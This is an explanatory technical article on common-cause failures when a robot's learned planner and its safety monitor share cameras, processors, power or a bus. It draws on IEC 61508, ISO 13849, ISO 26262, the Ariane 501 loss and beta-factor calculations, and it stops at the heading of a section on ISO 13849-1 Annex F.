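# Common-cause failure when a robot's learned planner and its safety functions share sensors, processors or a bus

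## How one shared part can disable a robot's planner and its safety function together

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems, such as the light curtain that halts a press or the detector that stops a robot before it reaches a person. Engineers often build these systems with two or more parallel paths so that the protection still works if one path fails. A common-cause failure (CCF) defeats this arrangement because a single cause disables several paths, or several functions, together.

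A robot's learned planner is software, usually a neural network trained on examples, that chooses the robot's motion from sensor data. Its developers cannot list in advance every situation in which it will choose badly, so they rely instead on a safety function to reduce a stated risk, for example by stopping the robot when a person comes near. Designers have good commercial reasons to let the planner and the safety function share cameras, processors and wiring, because sharing saves money, weight and space. But a fault in a shared camera can send the robot towards a person and at the same time keep the safety function from detecting that person.

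### A warehouse arm in three layouts

One example is a warehouse robot with an arm on a wheeled base. It drives along an aisle, lifts boxes off shelves and puts them in a bin. Its planner reads images from several cameras and issues new motion commands many times a second. People work in the same aisles. When someone comes within a distance that depends on the robot's speed and how quickly it can brake, the safety function must stop the robot before it touches them.

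The safety function includes a safety monitor, which observes the surroundings and decides when to intervene. A channel is a complete path from sensing to action that can carry out the function. Here, the channel consists of a sensor that detects the person, logic that triggers the stop, and a device that halts the motors.

Designers can arrange these parts in many ways. Three layouts cover most of the argument.

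| Layout | Sensor that the monitor uses | Where the monitor runs | What it shares with the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The planner's cameras | The planner's processor | Cameras and processor |
| B | The planner's cameras | A safety island | Cameras, and the chip around the island |
| C | Its own laser scanner | Its own safety controller | Neither sensor nor processor |

A safety island is a block on a larger chip with its own processor cores, clock and power supply, reserved for safety functions. The laser scanner in layout C sweeps a beam across the area around the base and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Its signal goes to a safety controller, a small computer built for protective tasks, which triggers safe torque off (STO). STO is a function of the motor drives that cuts off the energy that could turn the motors. Layouts A and B specify only the sensing and the computing,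 and leave open how the stop order reaches the motors. If that order travels over the same bus (the data line connecting the robot's electronics) as the planner's commands, the bus becomes another shared part.

If the processor in layout A hangs while the arm is swinging, the planner sends no new command and the monitor sends no stop. The arm keeps moving if the motor drives hold the last commanded speed. In layout B, the safety island has its own cores and clock, so it can keep running and order the stop.

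Even when the processor is healthy, low sun through a loading door can wash out the camera images. The island in layout B then works as designed, but the worker does not appear in the images it receives. Layout C copes better because its scanner measures reflections of its own beam and does not use the cameras. However, the scanner and cameras still ride on the same base, probably run off the same battery, and collect the same dust. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots that run on learned models, notes that redundant components may still depend on the same software, communication, calibration or power.

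### Demands, failures and integrity levels

A demand is an event where the safety function must act to prevent harm. For the warehouse arm, a demand arises whenever the planner keeps the robot moving towards someone who is too close. A planner that reliably slows down and steers around people produces few demands, while a poor one may produce dozens in a shift. The planner's quality therefore affects safety, even though nobody relies on the planner to keep people safe.

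A safety function can fail when it is needed because of a random hardware failure or a systematic failure. Random hardware failures, such as a cracked solder joint or a worn-out memory chip, happen at unpredictable times, and engineers describe them by a rate. Systematic failures come from the specification, the design or the training. Once its conditions are met, a systematic failure occurs with probability 1, according to the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a drilling-industry glossary entry that reproduces ISO wording. For example, if training has left a person detector unable to detect workers who crouch beside a pallet in dim light, it will miss the next worker who does so. Replacing the processor or adding a second copy of the detector does not fix this.

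Two families of standards grade safety functions. IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable systems in any industry, while ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls. In its guide *EN 61508*, the safety component maker Pilz recommends that end users and system integrators work with ISO 13849 or with IEC 62061, a machinery standard that uses the same levels as IEC 61508, because both are much less complex. Pilz expects IEC 61508 itself to be most useful to manufacturers of safety components. The builder of a warehouse arm is therefore likely to meet the IEC 61508 scale on a chip's data sheet and the ISO 13849 scale in the assessment of the finished machine.

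IEC defines four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to 4), and ISO defines five performance levels (PL a to e). For functions that face frequent demands, both scales are based on the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH). A dangerous failure is one that can leave the function unable to act when a demand comes.

| PFH (dangerous failures per hour) | SIL | PL |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | a |
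| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4 | none |

Each SIL band includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, a single robot running day and night would average one dangerous failure in about 1,140 years. A fleet of a thousand robots, each working 5,000 hours a year, would average one every two years at that rate, and five a year at 10⁻⁶ per hour. A dangerous failure can injure someone only if a person gets in the robot's way before a test or a technician finds the fault.

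IEC 61508 uses the average probability of failure per demand for functions that face a demand no more than once a year, such as many emergency shutdown valves. A robot working among people will almost always belong on the hourly scale instead.

The PFH figure covers hardware that wears out or breaks, but not systematic failures, whose probability cannot in general be quantified, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). A designer may still claim the target figure for a safety function if the design meets all the standard's requirements, including measures to avoid and control systematic faults. A claim of SIL 2 therefore rests on both the hardware calculation and a record of good practice in specification, design and testing. That record is weaker evidence for a learned person detector, whose faults lie in trained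 weights, where a reviewer cannot find them by reading the code.

The 2010 edition of the standard is still current, and the 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects the third edition in early 2027. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the new definitions, adds terms for artificial intelligence and for levels of independence. Designers who certify a robot before the third edition appears will use a text written before learned planners were a practical concern.

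### Common-cause failure and the loss of Ariane 501

IEC 61508 defines a common-cause failure as one in which one or more events cause concurrent failures of two or more separate channels in a multiple-channel system, and the system fails as a result. This is narrower than the everyday sense of the term. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), who quote the definition in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications for safety equipment from six installations in the Norwegian oil and gas industry. They concluded that common-cause failures make up a larger share of failures than reliability calculations typically assume, and that earlier predictions for redundant systems may therefore have been too optimistic.

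The distinction between root causes and coupling factors also applies to robots. A root cause is the basic reason a component fails, and a coupling factor is whatever exposes several components to that cause. A calibration error is a root cause, and it becomes a common-cause failure if the same operator calibrates every transmitter on a vessel. Removing either the root cause or the coupling factor prevents the joint failure.

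The other distinction, between a common-cause failure and the failure of a common component, came out of an incident in which several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. This first looked like a common-cause failure of the valves, but investigators found that all of them drew power from one hydraulic unit, which technicians had recently overhauled, probably leaving air in the lines. Hauge and colleagues treat the unit as a common component, which a reliability model should ideally include as a separate item. The cameras in layouts A and B are also common components, and an analyst who knows they are shared has no reason to cover them with a general allowance for common-cause failures.

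Two channels can also fail together without sharing a component. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two inertial reference systems, the units that measured the launcher's attitude and movement. One was active while the other ran as a standby, and the main computer would switch to the standby if it detected that the active unit had failed. The two units had identical hardware and software.

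Each unit ran an alignment routine that served no purpose after lift-off. The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Engineers had written the software for Ariane 4, where the value stayed within that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, so the value overflowed. The software raised an error, and the specification required the processor to shut down after any such error.

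The standby unit failed 36.7 seconds into the sequence, and the active unit failed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The main computer then had no working unit to switch to. It processed a diagnostic pattern from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Programmers had looked for this kind of error and identified seven variables that might overflow, but they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload under 80 per cent and partly because they believed that physical limits or a wide margin made an overflow impossible, which nobody checked against the Ariane 5 trajectory.

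The Board blamed a culture within the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. If failures are random, a unit that reports an error is probably broken and the other is probably fine, so it made sense to shut down the first and switch to the second. But this was a design error, and the same rule shut down two units whose hardware was healthy. In Hauge and colleagues' terms, the unprotected conversion was the root cause, and the identical software, flying the same trajectory, was the coupling factor. A robot that runs one person detector on two processors has the same weakness. The second processor protects well against a processor failure, but hardly at all against the detector missing a worker it was never trained to recognise.

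The Board recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best available data, because a rocket in flight has no safe way to stop. This remedy transfers less easily to an arm on a stable wheeled base, which usually can stop safely. However, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that an immediate stop can itself be hazardous while a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with someone. A two-legged version of the warehouse robot would be closer to the rocket, because it would have to balance.

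### Independence between channels and independence from the planner

People often mean different things when they call a robot's safety function "independent". They may mean that the channels inside it are independent of each other, so that a single cause cannot disable them all, or that the safety function is independent of the planner, whose errors it has to catch. A design can do well on either kind of independence and badly on the other.

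Suppose layout C has two laser scanners of the same model, each with its own controller. The safety function then has two channels, and neither uses the planner's cameras or processor. But both scanners run the same firmware, and an error in it could make both fail at once, much as the conversion error did on Ariane. The safety function has good independence from the planner, but it is doubtful that its two channels are independent of each other.

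Layout B can go wrong the other way. Suppose the safety island runs its logic on two cores with separate memory and constantly compares them. An assessor could reasonably rate the pair highly, because it is hard to think of an electrical fault that would corrupt both cores in the same way. But the images still come from the planner's cameras, so glare that leads the planner to drive at a worker also removes the worker from the data on which both cores agree. The same glare causes both the demand on the safety function and its failure to respond, so multiplying their separate probabilities greatly underestimates the chance that the planner and monitor fail together.

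Independence between a safety function's channels is different from independence between the safety function and the planner. This is clearest when the safety function has only one channel, because it has no other channel to be independent of but may or may not be independent of the planner.

The IEC's 2010 guidance on choosing integrity levels also separates the two matters, with one illustration of common causes that link a machine's ordinary control system to its safety system and another of common causes that link two safety systems. A robot's planner belongs to the ordinary control system. The scoring methods that engineers use day to day mainly cover failures shared between channels, because the definition of common-cause failure quoted above concerns channels in a multiple-channel system, and the usual summary number, the beta factor, is the fraction of a channel's failures that also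 disable the redundant channel. The planner is not a redundant channel, since nobody relies on it to stop the arm, so the failures it shares with the safety system do not enter the score.

In the Ariane accident, the rocket's self-destruct system was independent of the error that had disabled both inertial units and misdirected the nozzles, and the Board found that it worked as designed. The error did not affect it because the physical rupture of the links between the boosters and the core stage triggered it, which required no attitude data.

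## Listing what the planner and the safety function share

A dependency inventory is a table of everything that the planner and the safety function both rely on. A robot's designer can use it to check in advance how close the safety function comes to the independence of Ariane's self-destruct system. Hauge and colleagues analyse common-cause failures by root causes, coupling factors and defences, which also suit a robot's inventory as column headings. The inventory needs one more column for what each fault does to the planner, because a fault that blinds the monitor matters most when it also sends the robot towards someone.

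### Tracing both paths from the scene to the motor

The designer starts by drawing the planner's path. For the warehouse arm, this path runs from the light falling on a worker, through the lens, image sensor and cable, to the image-processing software, the neural network, the motion command and the motor drive. The designer then draws the safety function's path, from whatever senses the worker to whatever stops the motors, with a separate drawing for each channel. Any item that appears on both paths goes into the inventory.

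Many shared items carry no signal, so they do not appear on the drawings. A second pass covers whatever keeps the parts working, such as the bracket that holds a sensor, the battery, the fan, the clock and the operating system. A third pass covers people and processes, including who wrote the software, which images trained the networks, who calibrates the sensors and how new versions reach the robot. The two inertial units on Ariane 501 were separate boxes that ran the same software, and exposing that weakness would have required asking where the software came from.

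Designers can also overlook information that passes between the planner and the safety function. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, gives the example of a planner and a safety monitor that use the same incorrect state estimate (the calculated position and motion of the robot and its surroundings). Both could then accept an unsafe action, even if they run on separate processors.

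*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an architecture for autonomous systems in which a verified safety layer can safely use some information from the machine-learning layer it guards. The safety guarantee holds if the information comes from a function independent of the guarded one, which roughly means that the two functions are on separate branches of the software. On the warehouse arm, a monitor that guards against missed people could use a speed estimate computed from wheel sensors, but not one computed from the images in which the planner looks for people. The proof also assumes that the safety layer never produces a fault within its verified domain, so it does not cover a failure of a chip or power supply that both layers use.

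Some research monitors share almost everything with the planner. Those in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) read the planner's internal activations, the numbers its neural network computes on the way to an action. On a task with cups, the best monitor caught 8 of 14 failed attempts with one false alarm. It caught all six attempts that failed on the second cup but none of the four that failed on the first, because those four stopped before reaching any state the monitor had learned. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, which checks for statistical changes in the planner's actions and uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing. It detects failures as they occur and does not predict them. Monitors like these may reduce the number of demands on the safety function, but they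 depend too heavily on the planner to serve as the safety function themselves.

### The inventory for layouts A, B and C

For each shared item, the designer records the initiating event (what goes wrong), the coupling that carries it to both the planner and the safety function, the effect on each, and the defence. The table does this for the three warehouse layouts, assuming the robot has one battery. Where a layout leaves a choice open, the last column gives the condition.

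| Shared item | Initiating event | Coupling | Effect on planner and safety function | Defence | Layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens and mounting | A knock turns the camera | One camera feeds both | Both misplace the worker | Separate sensor on its own mount | A, B |
| Lighting | Low sun floods the image | Both need visible light | Both lose the worker | Sensor that supplies its own light | A, B |
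| Image processing | The camera driver repeats an old frame | One driver feeds both | Both act on a past scene | Frame counter and age check in the monitor | A, B |
| Calibration | A technician loads the wrong values | Both use one file | Both place the worker too far away | Regular check against a target at a known distance | A, B |
| State estimate | The software underestimates the robot's speed | The monitor reads the planner's estimate | Planner brakes late; monitor sets too short a stopping distance | Monitor measures speed itself | Any, if the monitor uses the estimate |
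| Clock | The clock jumps or drifts | Both trust the same timestamps | Planner mistimes motion; monitor takes old data as fresh | Separate clock and a comparison between the two | A; B for image timestamps |
| Power | Voltage dips as the motors accelerate | One battery | Both computers may reset | Separate regulators; loss of power leads to a stop | A, B, C |
| Cooling | The fan fails | One chip and heat sink | Planner slows; monitor may respond late | Temperature limit that triggers a stop; separate controller | A, B |
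| Memory | The planner overwrites the monitor's data | Shared memory | Planner carries on; monitor computes a wrong result | Hardware protection or separate memory | A; B for image buffers |
| Operating system | The system hangs | Both run under it | Both stop responding | Independent timer that triggers a stop | A |
| Libraries and tools | A library contains an error | Both programs include it | Both compute the same wrong result | Different code for the monitor | A; B and C if they reuse the library |
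| Training data | The images include no crouching workers | Both detectors learn from them | Both miss a crouching worker | Detection that does not rely on learning | A, B, if the monitor uses a learned detector |
| Bus | A faulty device floods the line | Commands and stop order use one line | Drives hold the last command; stop order arrives late or never | Separate stop line, or drives that stop when messages cease | Any, if the stop order uses the bus |
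| Developers | An engineer underestimates the loaded robot's braking distance | One team sets both limits | Planner drives too fast; monitor orders the stop too late | A second team measures braking with a full load | A, B, C |
| Update process | A faulty release reaches the robot | One package updates both | Both acquire new faults together | Separate releases, each with its own tests | A, B; C if one package updates both |

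*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also lists several of these events. The failures it lists include lost frames, mismatched timestamps, overheating and low voltage that disables several subsystems at once. Real projects will need more rows, such as one for the radio on a robot with a wireless link.

The table shows how much layout C still shares. Buying a scanner and a safety controller from an outside supplier removes the common cameras and most of the common software, but the robot's builder still sets the distance at which the scanner triggers a stop. If the builder bases that distance on a braking test with an empty gripper, the robot could hit a worker even though the scanner detected them correctly, because it needs more distance to stop when carrying a load.

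Rows also differ in how easily a designer can turn the fault into a stop. When an operating system hangs, it no longer sends messages, and a simple timer can detect this and stop the robot. When a calibration file is wrong, images still arrive on time and the monitor keeps computing, but it places a worker who is one metre away at two metres. Timers and message checks cannot catch faults that produce plausible data, so the designer should spend most effort on these. They include faults in lighting, calibration, training data and the developers' assumptions.

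Hardware defences have an advantage here. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety across the layers of a robot, describes the hardware layer as having a high degree of physical independence and treats it as the last tangible line of defence. A padded arm that cannot push hard enough to injure someone protects a worker even when every detector has missed them. But mechanical limits also restrict the work a robot can do, and an arm that lifts heavy boxes cannot be weak.

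### Couplings that the planner creates

A wiring diagram shows what the designers connected, but a planner can also create a coupling through the motions it chooses, even when every component is working properly.

If the monitor uses a camera on the warehouse arm's wrist, the planner controls where that camera points. If the planner turns the wrist towards a shelf, the monitor loses its view of the aisle, perhaps while the base is still rolling.

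The load can also block the view. *TriPilot-FF* (2026), which describes a system for remotely controlling a mobile two-armed robot, reports that a carried box hid nearby obstacles from the head camera, while the wrist cameras showed mainly the grasp and the surface of the object. The system used lidar (laser scanning) to sense the clearance around the base, and conveyed it to the operator as resistance in a foot pedal. *AdaptManip* (2026) reports a related problem in a humanoid robot, whose body and hands often hid the box it was carrying and made visual information unreliable.

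By similar triangles, a box of width *w* at distance *d* in front of a camera hides a strip of width *w* × *D*/*d* at distance *D*. A box 0.6 metres wide, held half a metre from the lens, hides a strip 2.4 metres wide at a distance of two metres, which may be the full width of the aisle.

Moving to a laser scanner does not always solve this. A scanner on the base can see under a box that the arm holds high, but a box that the robot pushes along the floor blocks its beam. *Uncertainty-Aware Non-Prehensile Manipulation with Mobile Manipulators under Object-Induced Occlusion* (2026) studied robots pushing objects of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 metres in simulation, and larger objects blocked more of the sensor's view. The researchers trained the robot to move in ways that reduced its uncertainty about what lay ahead. This improves the planner, but a safety function cannot rely on the planner to make those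 movements.

The planner also puts load on the processor. A larger neural network, or one that runs more often, draws more power and produces more heat, and an overheated chip slows itself down. In layout A the monitor slows with it. At 1.5 metres per second, every 100 milliseconds of extra delay adds 15 centimetres to the distance the robot travels before it starts to brake. The safety island in layout B shares the same silicon and heat sink, so it needs a temperature limit too.

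To find such couplings, the designer can go through the motions the robot can physically make and check how each affects the monitor's view, power and timing. The safety function should provide the defence. For example, the monitor can detect when its field of view is blocked and limit the robot's speed, regardless of the planner's commands.

### What IEC 61508 requires when safety and control share a system

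The preferred design under IEC 61508 keeps safety systems separate from the control system, according to *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), but the standard allows designers to combine the two under rules that protect the more critical functions from failures of the less critical ones. The main rule is clause 7.4.2.3 of Part 2, on the design of safety-related systems. In the final draft of the first edition, IEC (1999) told designers who put safety and non-safety functions in one system to treat all its hardware and software as safety-related unless they could show that the two kinds of function were "sufficiently independent". It explained that this meant no failure of a non-safety function causes a dangerous failure of a safety function. A designer who cites the clause in a safety argument should take the wording from the edition in force.

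In layout A, without proof of independence, the planner's neural network must itself meet the requirements of the safety function's SIL, which few teams could show. Demonstrating independence is more practical. Clause 7.4.2.5 requires designers to document both how they achieve it and the justification, and a completed inventory gives them much of that record.

According to a note to the clause, the safety and non-safety parts are independent enough if the probability of a dependent failure between them is sufficiently low compared with the highest SIL involved. If the processor in layout A hangs once per year of continuous running and the arm keeps moving each time, the rate is about 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, roughly a hundred times the upper limit for SIL 2.

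The note also covers more than the clause. Read literally, the clause concerns a planner failure that disables the monitor, such as the planner overwriting the monitor's memory. Sun glare in a shared camera is not a planner failure, so layout B could satisfy the literal wording and still leave the monitor unable to see the worker. The note's phrase, "dependent failure", covers this case. Notes in IEC standards explain requirements but do not add to them, so an assessor may not insist on the broader reading, but the designer should adopt it anyway.

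Part 1 of the standard sets conditions for leaving the control system itself outside the safety-related category. Omron's *Do control systems that place demands on a safety related system*, a support page that reproduces IEC guidance, lists four of them under clause 7.5.2.4:

- Designers must assume a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour for the control system.
- They must adequately demonstrate that it achieves the rate they assume.
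- They must determine all of its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes.
- They must keep it separate from, and independent of, every safety-related system.

A learned planner makes the third condition hard to meet. A cautious designer can avoid the problem by assuming that the planner may at any moment command any motion the drives allow, and building the safety function to handle this.

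Process plants have been deciding how much their control and safety systems should share for longer than robot builders have. The 61508 Association (2023) describes a range of designs, from older safety systems with no connection to plant control, through systems that share a network and an engineer's workstation, to a few that run control and safety in the same logic solver. Integrated systems are increasingly common. The Association states that all of these designs will have third-party certification to the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, so a buyer cannot tell from a certificate alone how much the two sides share. Even a shared workstation belongs in the inventory, because one faulty engineering tool can introduce errors into both.

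### Common-cause analysis in the third edition and in ISO 26262

The draft third edition of IEC 61508-2 makes common-cause analysis a formal requirement. iTeh Standards' *prEN IEC 61508-2:2025* (2025), a preview of the draft that IEC circulated for voting in February 2025, lists a new Annex E, "Common Cause Failure Analysis". The annex is normative, so designers must follow it to claim conformity. iTeh Standards' *prEN IEC 61508-6:2025* (2025) shows that the draft of Part 6 keeps its guidance on common-cause failure in informative annexes, which designers may use or ignore.

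After a general clause, Annex E has headings for the methodology, the propagation of common-cause failures, the architecture, the analysis itself and the common-cause initiators, which are the events that start such failures. The draft includes an example architecture and a table of initiators marked as non-exhaustive. The inventory above contains the same kinds of information. Its two paths describe the architecture, its second column lists initiators, and its coupling and effect columns show how each fault spreads. A team that has filled it in should have most of the material for an Annex E analysis, but will need to check its initiators against the published table.

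References to "Annex E" need care because Annex E of the 2010 edition covers semiconductors. The new edition moves this material to a separate document, IEC 61508-2-1.

The final vote on the new Part 2 closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-2 ED3* (2026), which still lists the edition as in development. Under the changes it summarizes, the new edition keeps the common-cause requirements in Annex E. Designers should check IEC's catalogue for publication before deciding which edition to follow. They should not rely on the 2025 draft for exact wording, because IEC marked it as subject to change.

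Part 9 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls for a comparable method called dependent failure analysis. Dependent failures include common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which the failure of one element causes another to fail. Under the standard, two elements are independent only if neither kind of failure can lead to the breach of a safety requirement. Freedom from interference is a weaker property that concerns only cascading failures. By these definitions, the island in layout B may be free from interference by the planner, but it is not independent because the two share cameras.

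ISO 26262 is also useful to robot designers because its analysis covers not only redundant channels but also a function and the safety mechanism that monitors it, which is how a planner and its safety monitor are related. Its guidance sorts couplings into classes, including shared resources, shared information inputs and components of identical type, which a robot team can use as a checklist. In Gofore's article *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a functional safety specialist expects the third edition of IEC 61508 to treat complex chips much as ISO 26262 does and to update its techniques for freedom from interference between software elements on the same hardware.

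None of these standards can guarantee that analysts will notice everything. Ladkin (2013), in *Separating critical software modules from non-critical software modules*, a message to a system safety mailing list, noted that IEC 61508 requires an analysis of non-interference and asked how anyone establishes that it "is done well". The nuclear industry addresses this partly through outside scrutiny. BSI's *BS IEC IEC 63160 Nuclear facilities* describes a standard that requires designers to document their defences against common-cause failure so that others can judge whether they are adequate. For a robot, the equivalent is to have an engineer from outside the project check the inventory for missing rows.

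### Safe-ROS, a verified monitor on the planner's computer

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, built a monitor whose decision rule they could verify mathematically, and ran it on the same hardware as the system it monitored. Their robot, a small four-wheeled vehicle for inspecting nuclear sites, used the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for exchanging messages between robot programs. The motion planner was ROS's standard navigation software, which uses probabilistic methods rather than a trained network, but the question of whether the monitor is independent of the planner is the same.

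The monitor's one rule was to stop the robot when an obstacle came within 5 centimetres. The researchers used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible behaviour of a program, to confirm that whenever the monitor records that the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually records that the robot has stopped. They also proved correct a model of the program that sits between the planner and the wheels and replaces the planner's speed commands with zero when the monitor signals a stop. In the laboratory they moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and it stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit.

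This robot's planner and monitor still share the lidar, the program that turns its readings into a flat scan, the computer and the vehicle. If the scan program stalls, the monitor receives no readings and so never detects a nearby obstacle. In the published code, the program that passes commands to the wheels then keeps forwarding whatever the planner sends. The proofs remain correct but don't cover this failure, because they start from the point where the monitor has already classified the robot as too close to an obstacle.

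Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a final deployment should have independent, diverse and segregated systems, ideally with different computers and redundant sensors. They write that limited resources led them to share hardware for a proof of concept. They kept some diversity by running the monitor in a Java environment outside ROS, while the navigation software uses Python and C++. Neither the operating system nor the container software that packages the programs has been formally verified to functional safety standards.

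They also concede that their model checker cannot express deadlines, so the verified property uses the word "eventually". At half a metre per second, a robot covers the 5-centimetre limit in a tenth of a second. If a busy planner delays the monitor by longer than that, the robot can reach the obstacle while the verified property still holds.

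## Scoring common-cause failure under IEC 61508 and ISO 13849

An inventory lists the parts that could fail together, but a claim of SIL 2 or PL d also needs a failure rate. IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 both use a questionnaire to allow for common-cause failure. The designer answers questions about the separation, design and maintenance of the redundant channels, and the total score determines the allowance. A designer can also use the questionnaires to compare the planner's path with the monitor's, but neither standard requires this.

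### The beta-factor model

The allowance takes the form of a beta factor. K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. It divides a channel's failure rate λ into an independent part and a common part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

If β is 2 per cent, one in every 50 failures of a channel also disables the redundant channel.

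In the version of layout C with two laser scanners, each scanner has its own controller, and either channel can stop the arm. Each channel has a dangerous failure rate of λ. We assume that the scanners have no built-in self-tests, so a failed channel goes unnoticed until a technician tests both channels, which happens every T hours.

Both channels work just after a test. After t hours, the probability that a particular channel has failed independently is about (1 − β)λt, as long as this number is small. The remaining channel fails independently at a rate of (1 − β)λ. Either channel can be the first to go, so at time t the pair loses its last working channel at a rate of 2 × (1 − β)λt × (1 − β)λ. The average value of t between tests is T/2, which makes the average rate ((1 − β)λ)²T. Common causes disable both channels at a rate of βλ, however recent the last test. The sum is the PFH of the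 pair:

PFH ≈ ((1 − β)λ)²T + βλ

With β at zero this reduces to λ²T, which also follows from the general formula for redundant systems in The 61508 Association's *Reliability*.

Suppose that λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour and the technician tests the scanners once a year, so T is 8,760 hours.

| β | Independent failures (per hour) | Common-cause failures (per hour) | PFH | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
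| 2% | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |
| 10% | 7.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |

The bands reflect only the hardware figure. A single scanner would have a PFH of 10⁻⁶, so adding a second lowers the PFH by a factor of about 35 if β is 2 per cent and about nine if β is 10 per cent.

Once β exceeds about 0.9 per cent in this example, common causes contribute more than independent failures, and reducing independent failures further brings little benefit. Testing monthly instead of yearly would cut the independent term by a factor of twelve, but with β at 10 per cent the PFH would still be just above 10⁻⁷, outside the SIL 3 band. With yearly tests, the pair reaches SIL 3 only if β is below about 9.3 per cent. The designer gets β from a questionnaire, so the answers can determine which SIL the pair reaches.

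A third identical scanner would be subject to the same limit, because in the model a common cause disables every channel. Rausand and Lundteigen show that the common-cause term is the same for a two-channel system as for a three-channel system that needs two working channels. IEC 61508 compensates with a table that adjusts β for larger numbers of channels. It also includes the binomial failure rate model as an alternative, in which common causes are random shocks that may disable only some of the channels.

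Diagnostic coverage is the fraction of dangerous failures that built-in tests detect. It splits λ into a detected rate, λ_DD, and an undetected rate, λ_DU. Each has its own beta factor, so the rate of common-cause failures becomes βλ_DU + β_Dλ_DD. If the scanners have 90 per cent coverage, with β at 2 per cent and β_D at 1 per cent, the total is 2 × 10⁻⁹ + 9 × 10⁻⁹, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The larger term consists of failures that the tests have already detected. If the arm stops immediately on detection, before anyone can come within reach, those failures cause no harm and only the smaller term matters.

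### The 37 questions of IEC 61508-6 Annex D

Annex D of IEC 61508-6 gives the standard's method for estimating β, which uses 37 questions in eight groups. The counts below come from Rausand and Lundteigen.

| Group | Questions | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|
| Separation and segregation | 5 | Whether the channels' signal cables run separately everywhere |
| Diversity and redundancy | 9 | Whether the sensors use different physical principles |
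| Complexity, design, application, maturity and experience | 6 | Whether the system is simple, with no more than ten inputs or outputs per channel |
| Assessment, analysis and feedback of data | 3 | Whether engineers analyse field failures and use the results in the design |
| Procedures and human interface | 8 | Whether technicians maintain the channels at different times |
| Competence, training and safety culture | 2 | Whether designers have training in the causes of common-cause failure |
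| Environmental control | 3 | Whether the system stays within the temperature, dust and vibration limits of its tests |
| Environmental testing | 1 | Whether tests have shown that the system withstands its environment |

The designer answers the questions separately for each subsystem, using one set of scores for logic and another for sensors and final elements (the devices that carry out the action, such as the drives that stop the arm). Only "yes" answers score, and each earns an X score, a Y score or both. X is the part of a measure's value that improves when the channels have good diagnostics, and Y is the rest.

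Diagnostics can help because common causes do not always disable both channels at once. Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish sudden shocks from failures that spread over a period of increased stress, such as heat or vibration. If a hot enclosure disables one scanner at noon and would disable the other at three, a self-test at 12:01 can stop the arm before the second one fails. There is no time for this if a voltage spike destroys both scanners at once.

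The designer therefore calculates two totals and looks up both in the same table. S = ΣX + ΣY gives β for undetected failures, and S_D = (Z + 1)ΣX + ΣY gives β_D for detected ones. Z runs from 0 to 2 and increases with diagnostic coverage and test frequency. For logic, a Z of 2 requires at least 99 per cent coverage and a test every minute or faster.

| Score (S or S_D) | β for logic | β for sensors and final elements |
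|---|---|---|
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |
| 45 to below 70 | 2% | 5% |
| 70 to below 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |

Suppose the two scanners score 30 points in each column. S is 60, so β is 5 per cent. If their diagnostics justify a Z of 1.5, S_D is 2.5 × 30 + 30 = 105, and β_D is 2 per cent.

Process engineers often use values at the pessimistic end of the range for field equipment. A worked calculation in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) uses 10 per cent for a pressure transmitter and for a valve assembly, and 1 or 2 per cent for logic solver parts. A robot's sensors are also its most exposed parts, because they sit on the outside of the machine, where one pallet can hit two of them.

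IEC 62061 has a shorter checklist with six groups, which Rausand and Lundteigen expect many users to find simpler. According to iTeh Standards, the draft third edition of IEC 61508-6 keeps the questionnaire for whole systems and adds separate methods for redundancy on a circuit board and inside a complex chip.

### The 100 points of ISO 13849-1 Annex F

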